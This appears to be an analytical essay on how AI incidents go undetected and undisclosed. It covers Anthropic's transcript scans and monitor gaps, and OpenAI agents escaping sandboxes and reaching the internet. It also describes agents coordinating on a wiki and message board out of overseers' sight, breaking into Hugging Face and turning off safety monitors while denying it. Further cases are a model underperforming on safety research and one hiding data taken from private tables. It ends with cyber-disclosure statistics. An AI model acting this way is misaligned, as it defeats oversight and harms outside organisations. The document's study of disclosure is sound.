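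Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts from the team that probes its models for dangerous abilities, from many tests unrelated to cyber security, from training, and from the logs of helper agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (just under 2%), which Claude then reviewed.

| Search | Transcripts covered | Method | Result |
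| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2026 | 141,006 runs | Search by an AI agent | 3 incidents |
| August 2026 | The set that the July search missed | Scan of the missing set | 1 more incident |
| After the fourth incident | About 481 million | Scan for signs of internet access, then review of 9.2 million by Claude | The same 4, and no others of similar or worse severity |

### What the searches could miss

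The widest search covered only events that left signs of internet access. If a model damaged Anthropic's internal systems or misled its staff without contacting an outside address, the transcript could be among the 472 million that Claude never reviewed.

Milder events are also missing from the count. In a separate check of recent internal tests, Anthropic found "various" faults in its test environments that models had used, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere. Some of these were probably near-misses, but Anthropic didn't say how many faults it found.

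Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence that the scan would detect an unknown one. A scan that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The four are also similar, because all happened in cyber tests that Irregular built, and a scan that detects one is likely to detect the others.

Claude did the reading in the second stage, and the text a model reads can mislead it. Anthropic later tested whether several safeguards would have caught the three main incidents.

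| Safeguard | How it works | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New live monitors | Block an action before it happens | Caught these behaviours reliably |
| Cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5, a released model | Screen for prohibited cyber activity | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers from the automatic mode of Claude Code, a coding tool | Block dangerous actions by agents | Would have blocked two of the three |
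| New offline monitors | Read the model's written reasoning after the run | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

The offline monitor missed the incident because it treated as true Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. This was also the incident whose misalignment worried Anthropic most. The scan of 481 million transcripts did pick it out, but Anthropic already knew about it by then. The scan might have missed an undiscovered case with equally persuasive reasoning.

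When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The FAA's reviewers had a similar problem with the alerts around Reagan airport.

People can disagree about how to classify an incident even after they find it. In July Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. After a longer study of the same transcripts, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that this was misalignment. A list limited to misalignment incidents would therefore have left out all three in July and included them after the longer study.

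METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Its initial agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, as well as interviews in which staff may share confidential information. METR could therefore look for events that Anthropic's scans missed, which would test Anthropic's own count of four better than rereading the known cases.

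### The warning that stayed with one team at OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that part of the company had seen agents misbehave before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was training research models in May and June, and in many of the training environments the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages, asking about a missing file. Agents went on to use the store as a message board, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May.

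On 4 July, heavy agent activity brought the store down. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Its security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, and the company restarted its cyber tests. But the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. By 8 July, agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

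OpenAI had detected the behaviour in May, but the information did not reach the people who needed it, so better monitors would not have fixed the problem. An internal report might not have prevented the attack, but it would have given the security team a reason to keep the tests switched off. The repair also removed some of the evidence, because rebuilding the store wiped the message board.

Accounts differ on who discovered the attack. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, four days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks. It also states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned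 it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

OpenAI found more misbehaviour in its old training transcripts after using hindsight to improve its monitors. The monitors showed that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack.

Activity on the message board was also concentrated in a small part of the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A reviewer with time to read only a fifth of the transcripts would probably have learned far more from the unsolved tasks than from a random fifth. Developers that can't review everything can therefore benefit from choosing which transcripts to read, but they can't scale up the results from such a sample to estimate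 a total.

In September, OpenAI began rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

### OpenAI's growing public list

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, with six reports of model behaviour from the previous six months. It has since added more, and California has alleged a much larger total.

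| Date in 2026 | Count | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 September | 6 | OpenAI's first misalignment reports |
| 16 October | 19 | Cases on OpenAI's disclosure page |
| 20 October | 21 | The same, plus two newly published cases |
| 16 November | At least 80 | Losses of control during testing, according to California |

The published list grew mainly because OpenAI found and disclosed old events. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The earliest was from January. The list's growth in the autumn therefore does not reflect a surge in misbehavior by the models at that time.

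Four of the 19 cases were new that week, all from June, and OpenAI labelled two of them critical. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its request. In the other, a model looking up public data got into an organisation's internal system and made changes there. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report, adds that this model took 147,451 rows from private tables and did not report its actions to its evaluators. The other two cases were a payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and an agent's connection to the internet from a sealed environment.

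OpenAI did not learn of three of the four cases until August or September, and at least one of those three must have been critical. In the hospital-bed case, an AI model graded the agent's answers in time to affect its training but did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem.

In the two cases that OpenAI published on 20 October, AI agents turned off safety monitoring. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that one agent took an instruction not to send workplace chat messages as permission to switch off safety alerts. The other removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Counting each of those would bring the total above 21.

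Events like these make stored transcripts a less complete record than radar, because an agent with enough access can interfere with the system that records it, while radar keeps tracking an aircraft whatever its pilot does. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors* also mentions that researchers found agents had tried to hide hacking attempts by erasing records or making them inaccessible. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents.

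California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those events, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address misaligned behaviour and that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

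If all 21 published cases were among the 80, OpenAI would know of nearly three unpublished incidents for each published one. But the lists probably overlap only in part, because the two cases of agents interfering with monitors happened during internal coding work and the state's figure is for testing. Even if the total of 80 is correct, it includes only the events that OpenAI noticed.

OpenAI also decides which cases to publish. It has promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI has said it was still notifying outside parties whom its models had affected in less significant ways. OpenAI may never publish separate reports on some of those events.

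### What continuous monitoring adds

Developers can find problems before a scandal exposes them by reading transcripts as they arrive, as OpenAI does with the coding agents its own staff use. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI's system covers more than 99.9% of the traffic, reviewing each interaction within 30 minutes of completion and sorting it by severity. The remaining traffic comes from custom or local set-ups. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes these agents as high-risk because they can reach internal systems and inspect the safeguards around them.

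Even with 99.9% coverage, the capture rate would be about 50% if the monitor detected only half of the problems in the sessions it read. The unread sessions could matter too. There would be up to 10,000 of them in every 10 million, and sessions on custom set-ups may go wrong more or less often than others.

The number of flags is also a poor measure of the number of incidents. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers who use its models, says that a flag means only that somebody should review what the agent did. The monitor can miss real problems and flag legitimate work, so there could be more or fewer flags than incidents.

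OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes further limits. Users, tasks and settings change over time, which makes it hard to compare counts between models, and a rare failure may not appear until monitoring has run for a long time. When a safeguard blocks an action, OpenAI also can't see what the model would have done next. The log of a near-miss therefore contains the blocked command but not the harm it might have caused.

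OpenAI has published one partial test of what its monitors miss, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, a model that could work alone for very long periods took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed, and the company paused access to it. OpenAI then built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

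The replays tested the monitor only on kinds of behaviour OpenAI already knew about, and the model might not misbehave the same way twice. The result also covered only one model in one setting. OpenAI reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, its security staff were connecting a different model's test runs to the attack on Hugging Face.

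Some misbehaviour is hard for a monitor to recognise. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's finding that one of its models met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with 16% on matching tasks presented as work on AI capabilities. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. The monitors did not flag it as misalignment, and a search for break-ins would not have found it either. Marcus Williams, also quoted there, saw no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

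Outside evaluators may eventually measure how much the monitors miss. In November OpenAI gave four organisations access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Apollo Research will examine whether existing safeguards would detect a model that secretly worked against its developer.

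### Counts from other testers

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8% of runs, nearly 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's July search.

The test conditions probably explain most of that difference. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's search covered every run in which Claude could have obtained access, including many in which it presumably never did. The institute and Anthropic also counted different things, since an unauthorised action is not always a break-in. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, where people rarely ask a model to attack anything.

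Other companies' disclosures are harder to turn into rates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) names Meta among the organisations that disclosed models leaving their test environments during cyber tests. Irregular and Anthropic are investigating the incidents in Irregular's environments. If Irregular supplied similar environments to other developers, its records could reveal cases that no single developer would find.

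Companies also test each other's models. In October Cohere, an AI developer, said that a model from its competitor Alibaba had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sealed test, according to The Vanguard USA. A company has much less to lose by reporting a competitor's near-miss than its own, so such tests could reveal events that the original developer would not disclose, though they could also make a competitor look worse than it is.

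The largest published figure comes from Axios, a US news site, which cited unnamed sources in September 2026 when it reported that tens of thousands of events were under investigation. The total mixes deliberate tests, failed attempts and real breaches. If there were 30,000 events, 30 would be real breaches at a rate of one in 1,000, but 1,500 would be at a rate of one in 20. Without a breakdown, readers can tell little from the total about how many serious incidents remain hidden. It does suggest that developers' internal lists may be far longer than their public ones.

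### Are most of the hidden events trivial?

The logs give some support to the view that where many events are hidden, most are trivial. Anthropic's widest scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts and found only four incidents at the highest severity level. Most of the flags must have been harmless, because a web address in a transcript is not misbehaviour. OpenAI's replays also support this view, since the company judged everything the new safeguards missed to be minor.

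That judgement depends on what counts as minor. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI listed this as low severity, perhaps because little was at stake on that machine, but the outcome depended on luck. Participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments also tended to judge near-misses by how they ended.

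Unlike airlines, AI developers can check whether a good outcome was luck by restarting the model from a point in the transcript and seeing what it does on other attempts. Anthropic did this with the research model that had stopped its attack after recognising a real target, and on most of the other attempts the model continued the attack. The original run looked reassuring in July, when Anthropic noted that its newest model had stopped unprompted, but the reruns suggest that it was lucky.

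Rerunning an event is a partial substitute for the calculation that US nuclear regulators make. Reruns can show how often a model would have continued an attack, but not how much damage the attack would have done. A developer could rerun a random sample of the events it labelled minor and report how many turned out worse, which would be more informative than a severity label based on what happened once.

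A trivial event can also be an early sign of a severe one. The first note on OpenAI's message board was a question about a missing file. On its own, it would rate lowest on almost any severity scale, but two months later agents were using a rebuilt version of the same board to coordinate an attack. Most hidden events may well be harmless individually, but a company that discards them could lose a useful warning.

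### Do victims bring severe events to light?

Hugging Face is the best example of a victim noticing an attack. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own agents. But this attack was unusually easy to notice. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the California complaint, and they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

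Quieter break-ins went unnoticed. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected anything. Anthropic's own count omitted the January incident for about seven months. Anthropic considers these incidents serious, and one exposed several hundred rows of live data, so they were not too trivial to notice.

Searches of a developer's logs turn up events that victims had not reported, because the developer would already have known about the others. A list made from such searches will therefore make victims look less observant than they are. But Anthropic's first disclosure covered all the break-ins of this kind it had found at the time, and it had learned of none of them from a victim's complaint.

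A victim who does notice may not know whom to contact. The public registry where Mythos 5 had uploaded its malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour. The package would have looked to the registry like any other malware. Anthropic identified the source when it searched its transcripts, and then told the registry what had happened. Neither the registry's evidence nor Anthropic's was enough alone to put the event on a list of AI incidents.

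Outsiders can see the result of an escape, and even find it useful, without knowing that the model disobeyed an instruction. In a test at OpenAI, the long-running model got around restrictions on outside access and posted its work to a public coding competition, although OpenAI had told it to post the results only in the company's internal chat. OpenAI soon withdrew the entry, but several competitors, who had no way to see that instruction, had already used the entry's method in their own submissions and credited the original.

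Some severe events have no outside victim. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents also gained access to the company's internal networks and full administrator access to a research cluster. No customer lost data or service, so customers had nothing to report.

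## Incidents found by outsiders, and what public databases miss

When outsiders find an AI incident that its developer has not published, the developer may have missed it or may have known about it and not disclosed it. Better detection might have revealed the attack on Hugging Face sooner. But OpenAI had known about another episode for weeks and had chosen not to publish it when outside researchers made it public in September 2026.

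### Seventeen thousand posts on a dormant wiki

In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents posted about 17,000 times under more than 3,700 names on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were working on timed research tasks and used the pages to pass each other answers. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that they also exchanged tips on cheating and on hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

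The first posts appeared on 24 May, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. A moderator noticed them on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. On 16 June the agents became far more active, making about 13,000 edits over the next week. They also created backup pages in response to deletions of the originals. On 21 June someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco visited the site, browsing as a person would. The editing stopped the next day.

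Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and fellow researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. They and two colleagues rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published them. Willison then turned the data into a searchable database so others could check the findings.

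The researchers had to work out who was behind the posts. About half of the user names referred to OpenAI, and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither fact proves much, because anyone can choose the name "OpenAIResearcher" and rent a Microsoft server. The visits from OpenAI's network were stronger evidence, and OpenAI's confirmation settled the question.

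The discovery also depended on luck. Thousands of posts stood out because the site was otherwise unused, and on a busy site they might have gone unnoticed. The wiki's software had also kept the deleted text, without which the researchers could have reconstructed much less.

### What OpenAI knew and what it promised

Before the researchers published their report on 4 September, OpenAI told Reuters it could not respond to findings it had not seen. It also denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The next day it confirmed the episode in a statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications. It said it had handled the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident because the attack harmed the security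 of both companies, but had considered the wiki episode similar to misalignment it had already described.

OpenAI did not say when it learned of the episode. Unnamed employees told Reuters that the company had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. If the people who visited the wiki on 21 June understood what they saw, OpenAI stayed silent for about 11 weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that executives were dealing with the Hugging Face breach at the time.

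OpenAI's explanation has some merit, because a careful reader of its earlier publications would have known that agents had used the internet in unintended ways. But nobody can count events from a general description, and the owner of a wiki can't learn from it who has been filling the wiki with messages. The policy would also have hidden near-misses systematically. If a company publishes events that damage somebody's security and files the rest as research, it will file most near-misses as research.

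Direct questions did not reveal the episode either. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer. A regulator may have known more than the public did. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but it would not say when the report arrived, so OpenAI could have sent it before or after the story broke.

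It is unclear whether any law required OpenAI to report the episode. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that US transparency laws would not cover it. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well.

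OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misalignment and published it 11 days later, along with the first entries in what became its public list of cases. Any employee can now flag an event for the safety and alignment teams to investigate. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says that OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify outsiders, have no fixed timetable. The wiki episode would probably have counted as complex, since the agents had written to several outside sites.

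OpenAI described its first six reports as an initial set rather than a full account of the cases it knew about, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. NDTV also mentions an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages, which OpenAI acknowledged only after others reported it.

### The search for more sites

Once people knew what to look for, they found more sites, 12 according to Fortune (2026). A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that the original researchers had added ten sites to their report and that a group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds were a handful of posts, and nobody had independently confirmed many of them. The volunteers could read the messages but usually couldn't tell which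 company's agents had written them.

A site's owner has better evidence than a volunteer because it can search its own server logs. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its logs and published the results on 5 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). It found unapproved edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. It believed OpenAI had run the agents, and it found no evidence that they had compromised its systems or data. The failed exploit attempts are near-misses in the ordinary sense, and they became public about a month after the wiki story prompted people to look.

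These finds can't be used to estimate what share of events public lists capture. A researcher who finds an event that OpenAI has already published has nothing new to announce, so nearly everything that outsiders announce was missing from the record. To estimate the share, outsiders would have to search a fixed set of sites and count every event they found, including those already on a public list. If they found 20 events and five were on the list, the list would hold about a quarter of the events that such a search can find. This estimate would still exclude events that never left a developer's own systems.

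### Cyber-attacks that firms disclosed and attacks that others exposed

Research on cyber-attacks offers a larger sample of events that became public against a company's wishes. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, studied 276 attacks on 156 US-listed companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider discovered it after the firm had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. Some attacks became public through customers whose data had been stolen, and others through the hackers. In a third group, an outsider found the attack and the firm replied that it was immaterial, meaning too small to matter to investors.

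| | Firm disclosed the attack | Firm withheld it and outsiders exposed it | Firm called it immaterial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 | 86 |
| Share-price change around the news, to three days after | −0.33% | −1.47% | +0.27% |
| Share-price change to 30 trading days after | −0.72% | −3.56% | +0.95% |
| Average severity, from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 | 3.08 |
| Average market value of the firm | $48 billion | $27 billion | $85 billion |

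The price changes are relative to the whole stock market, and only those for withheld attacks differ reliably from zero. Amir and colleagues infer that firms disclose mild attacks and hide severe ones. Earlier studies relied mostly on disclosed attacks, which would explain why they often found little effect on share prices.

Amir and colleagues also estimated how suspicious investors have to be before a firm discloses an attack, using Dye's model of firms that may or may not have news. In that model, investors mark down every silent firm by the chance that it is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average loss from a hidden attack. A firm gains by disclosing only if its actual loss is smaller than this markdown. At the cut-off the two are equal, so

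chance that a silent firm is hiding an attack = loss at the cut-off ÷ average hidden loss.

Hidden losses, measured from the exposed attacks, average 3.56%. Amir and colleagues assumed that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the cut-off, so the cut-off is twice the disclosed average, or 1.44%. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives 40%. This is a level of investor suspicion, not the share of attacks that firms hide. Investors rarely have reason to be that suspicious of a particular firm, so the researchers conclude that voluntary disclosure is rare. The 40% is sensitive to the method. The shorter price window gives 45%, the firms' own damage figures give 69%, and dropping the even-spread assumption lowers the minimum to 20%.

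The study does give a minimum for the share of attacks that firms withhold. Excluding immaterial cases, 47 of the 190 attacks had been withheld, or about one in four. The true share must be higher because the sample contains no attack that stayed secret. How much higher depends on how often outsiders expose withheld attacks. If they expose half, another 47 attacks stayed hidden, or about one for every four public ones. If they expose one in 20, nearly 900 stayed hidden, or almost five for each public one.

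One of the study's statistical checks suggests a larger gap. Amir and colleagues compared the breaches in their data with the totals in annual reports by the telecoms company Verizon, which pool mostly anonymous cases from more than 70 security firms and other organisations. About 38% of the breaches in the information industry were publicly known, roughly eight times the average. That puts the average near 5%, or about 19 unknown breaches for each known one. The ratio is likely to be lower for listed companies alone, because many of the anonymous victims were probably private companies with no shareholders to inform.

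### Whether the hidden attacks were worse

Share prices make the finding that firms hide their worst attacks look stronger than it is. Outsiders are more likely to discover a large theft than a small one, so the withheld attacks that were exposed were probably more severe than withheld attacks in general. The direct measures of harm also show weaker differences between withheld and disclosed attacks. The gap in severity scores is 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, and chance could plausibly explain it. Only 32 firms in the two groups published a damage figure, which averaged 1.8% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones.

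Investors may also have been punishing the concealment itself. Amir and colleagues tested this by comparing firms incorporated in states with strict breach-reporting laws to firms incorporated elsewhere, and concluded that concealment alone did not lower share prices. But the estimated effect was positive over the short window and negative over the long one, so the test seems too weak to show whether it did.

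Other evidence suggests that managers knew the withheld news was important. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before withheld attacks became public. The 2018 study found that companies whose top executives held a lot of stock relative to salary withheld 33% of attacks, against 23% at other companies, and that the attacks they withheld were more severe. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), the researchers' summary on the law-school website CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that firms call attacks immaterial but are probably worried about lawsuits.

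If these results hold, they cast doubt on the idea that hidden events are mostly trivial. By the earlier inequality, a firm hides its worst events if what it loses by reporting, *D*, rises faster with severity than the chance of exposure, *q*. That chance is fairly high for a severe attack in which credit cards are stolen, but it may be close to zero when an AI agent takes over part of its developer's own network.

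### How public lists of AI incidents collect their cases

The agents' posts had been on public pages since May, but a database built from news reports could not have included the episode before the press covered it in September. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) describes how the AI Incident Database collects news reports that people submit and merges those about the same event into one entry. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of the coverage.

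| List | How it gathers cases | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | People submit news reports and editors merge them | 1,140 incidents in 2025 |
| OECD monitor | Mostly automatic collection from news | About 330 reports a month in 2025 |
| MITRE's incident-sharing site | Companies report attacks on AI systems and other malicious acts in confidence | Not public |
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | Records incidents involving autonomous AI agents | 30 since 2022 |

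The figures for the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor come from Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, which also describes the site run by MITRE, a US non-profit. ITWeb gives the figure for the Vienna list.

Journalists usually hear about an AI incident from a victim, a court case or a leak, so they are more likely to learn of harm from products that people already use. The AI Incident Database fits this pattern. Since 2023, deepfake videos have accounted for more incidents than self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Reports of people using AI maliciously, especially for scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022.

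Victims often can't say which company's model was involved. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 have an unknown developer, because a person who sees a scam advert on Facebook can't tell which tool produced it. Even if developers opened their internal records, nobody could match those incidents to them.

News coverage also makes the counts an unreliable measure of change. Reports in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, which Atherton attributes partly to closer media scrutiny.

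News-based lists also leave out most of the information that would show how close an event came to disaster. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that reporting to the databases is voluntary and that they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. Without it, a reader often can't tell whether a safeguard stopped the agent or the agent ran out of time. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request.

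### How much the lists overlap

Nobody appears to have published data on how much the AI incident lists overlap, but research on cyber-attacks shows how large the gaps can be. Amir and colleagues took 186 incidents from a commercial database, then found another 158 breaches at companies listed on the stock market in a public database. The commercial database was missing nearly half of the combined 344.

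The sizes of the AI lists give only a rough idea of their overlap. At its 2025 pace, the OECD monitor added as many reports every three and a half months as the AI Incident Database then held in total. Even if the monitor included every incident in the database, the database would lack most of the monitor's entries. But some of the monitor's entries are duplicates, as its treatment of the wiki episode shows.

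- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the episode to May 2023.
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024.
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines it with the attack on Hugging Face.

AI software wrote all three summaries. Someone counting entries would count one episode three times, and someone plotting them by date would place two of them years too early. A program that matched lists by date would also fail to link them. If every event in the monitor had three entries, its 330 reports a month would describe only 110 events.

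Totals also depend on whether a repeated failure counts once or every time. ITWeb's article mentions OpenAI's disclosure of 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms, and counting each one separately would nearly triple the Vienna list's total. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend on the press, so they would tend to include the same famous cases and miss the same obscure ones. A high overlap between them therefore wouldn't show that they were nearly complete, which is a problem for any estimate based on overlapping lists.

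### Seven incidents in securities filings

Company filings are a public record that doesn't depend on journalists. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked how many known AI incidents appear in them. Of the 1,389 incidents they took from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, they matched 307 to 21 companies listed in the United States.

For each incident, they read the annual, quarterly and special reports that the company filed over the next 12 months. They graded the closest match, from a disclosure of the incident itself, through a related legal consequence or a general warning about the same kind of risk, to nothing related. They fixed the design in advance, and a second person checked the company matching without seeing the first person's answers. They found seven of the 307 incidents in the filings.

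Company filings disclosed seven of the 307 incidents, or 2.3%, and left out about 43 for each one they disclosed. All 307 were already public, since that was how they had entered the database, so the study measures how much an investor would miss by reading only company filings. It doesn't cover events that never reached the press, so 43 to 1 is not a ratio of hidden to public incidents.

A company that leaves an incident out of its filings hasn't necessarily broken the rules either. It has to disclose an event only if the event is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would care about it. A $50 million settlement could ruin a small firm, but it is 0.005% of the value of a company worth $1 trillion. The 307 incidents involved only 21 companies, so many probably happened at firms large enough to absorb them. Similarly, the cyber study found that the firms that called their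 attacks immaterial were worth the most on average.

Materiality is also a poor test for near-misses. If a safeguard stops an agent before it does any damage, the company has lost nothing and may never need to tell investors, even if the same fault could later cause a disaster. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) uses the cyber security rules as a model for reporting AI incidents to investors. Any such rule would have to define which AI events count by more than the company's losses.

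Researchers could learn more about what the AI Incident Database misses by searching in the opposite direction, first reading the filings for AI incidents and then checking how many of those incidents are in the database. That would still leave out private companies, including OpenAI at the time of the wiki episode.

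## How long disclosure takes

Some events missing from public lists are disclosed later. OpenAI's September list of six misalignment cases left out most of that summer's incidents that the company had published by late October.

The delay is the sum of the detection lag, from the event until the developer notices it, and the disclosure lag, from then until publication. On 26 June 2026 an OpenAI model that needed tokens for a coding task took them from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet. The tokens belonged to a test network and had no real-world value. OpenAI discovered the case on 25 September and published it on 15 October, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026). The detection lag was 91 days and the disclosure lag was 20. A rule requiring OpenAI to publish within a day of discovery would have made the case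 public less than three weeks earlier, while a monitor that flagged the payment on the day it happened could have shortened the delay by three months.

### How quickly firms notice intruders

Cyber security companies have for years measured the detection lag, which they call "dwell time". *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers.

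Mandiant's sample leaves out victims that dealt with an intruder themselves, hired a competitor or never noticed the intrusion. Leaving out the last group makes the median look shorter than it is. Ransomware probably has the same effect, because an attacker who demands money has to tell the victim about the attack.

Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days largely to intruders who hid for longer, often in network equipment that usually lacks standard monitoring. Firms may not have become worse at detection, since the share of victims that found the first evidence themselves rose from 43% to 52% over the same period. Better searching can also lengthen the median by turning up older intrusions. Anthropic's average detection lag, for example, went up when a more thorough search found its January incident in August.

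Security chiefs give a much shorter figure. In a survey of 600 of them by the security company Trellix, respondents said it takes about seven hours to detect an "insider incident", and most counted AI agents as insiders, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). Mandiant's median is 48 times as long, but the two samples cover different events, and many insider incidents are careless mistakes by staff. The seven hours are the respondents' own estimate, which can't include incidents their companies missed. Trellix and Mandiant both sell security services.

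Dwell time ends when the victim learns of the intrusion, so it doesn't include the wait for a public notice. That wait is harder to measure, and the study of withheld cyber-attacks by Amir, Levi and Livne doesn't show whether a typical firm stayed silent for a week or a year. US law requires listed companies to tell investors about a material cyber incident within four business days, but the period starts when the company decides that the incident is material, so a slow decision postpones the deadline.

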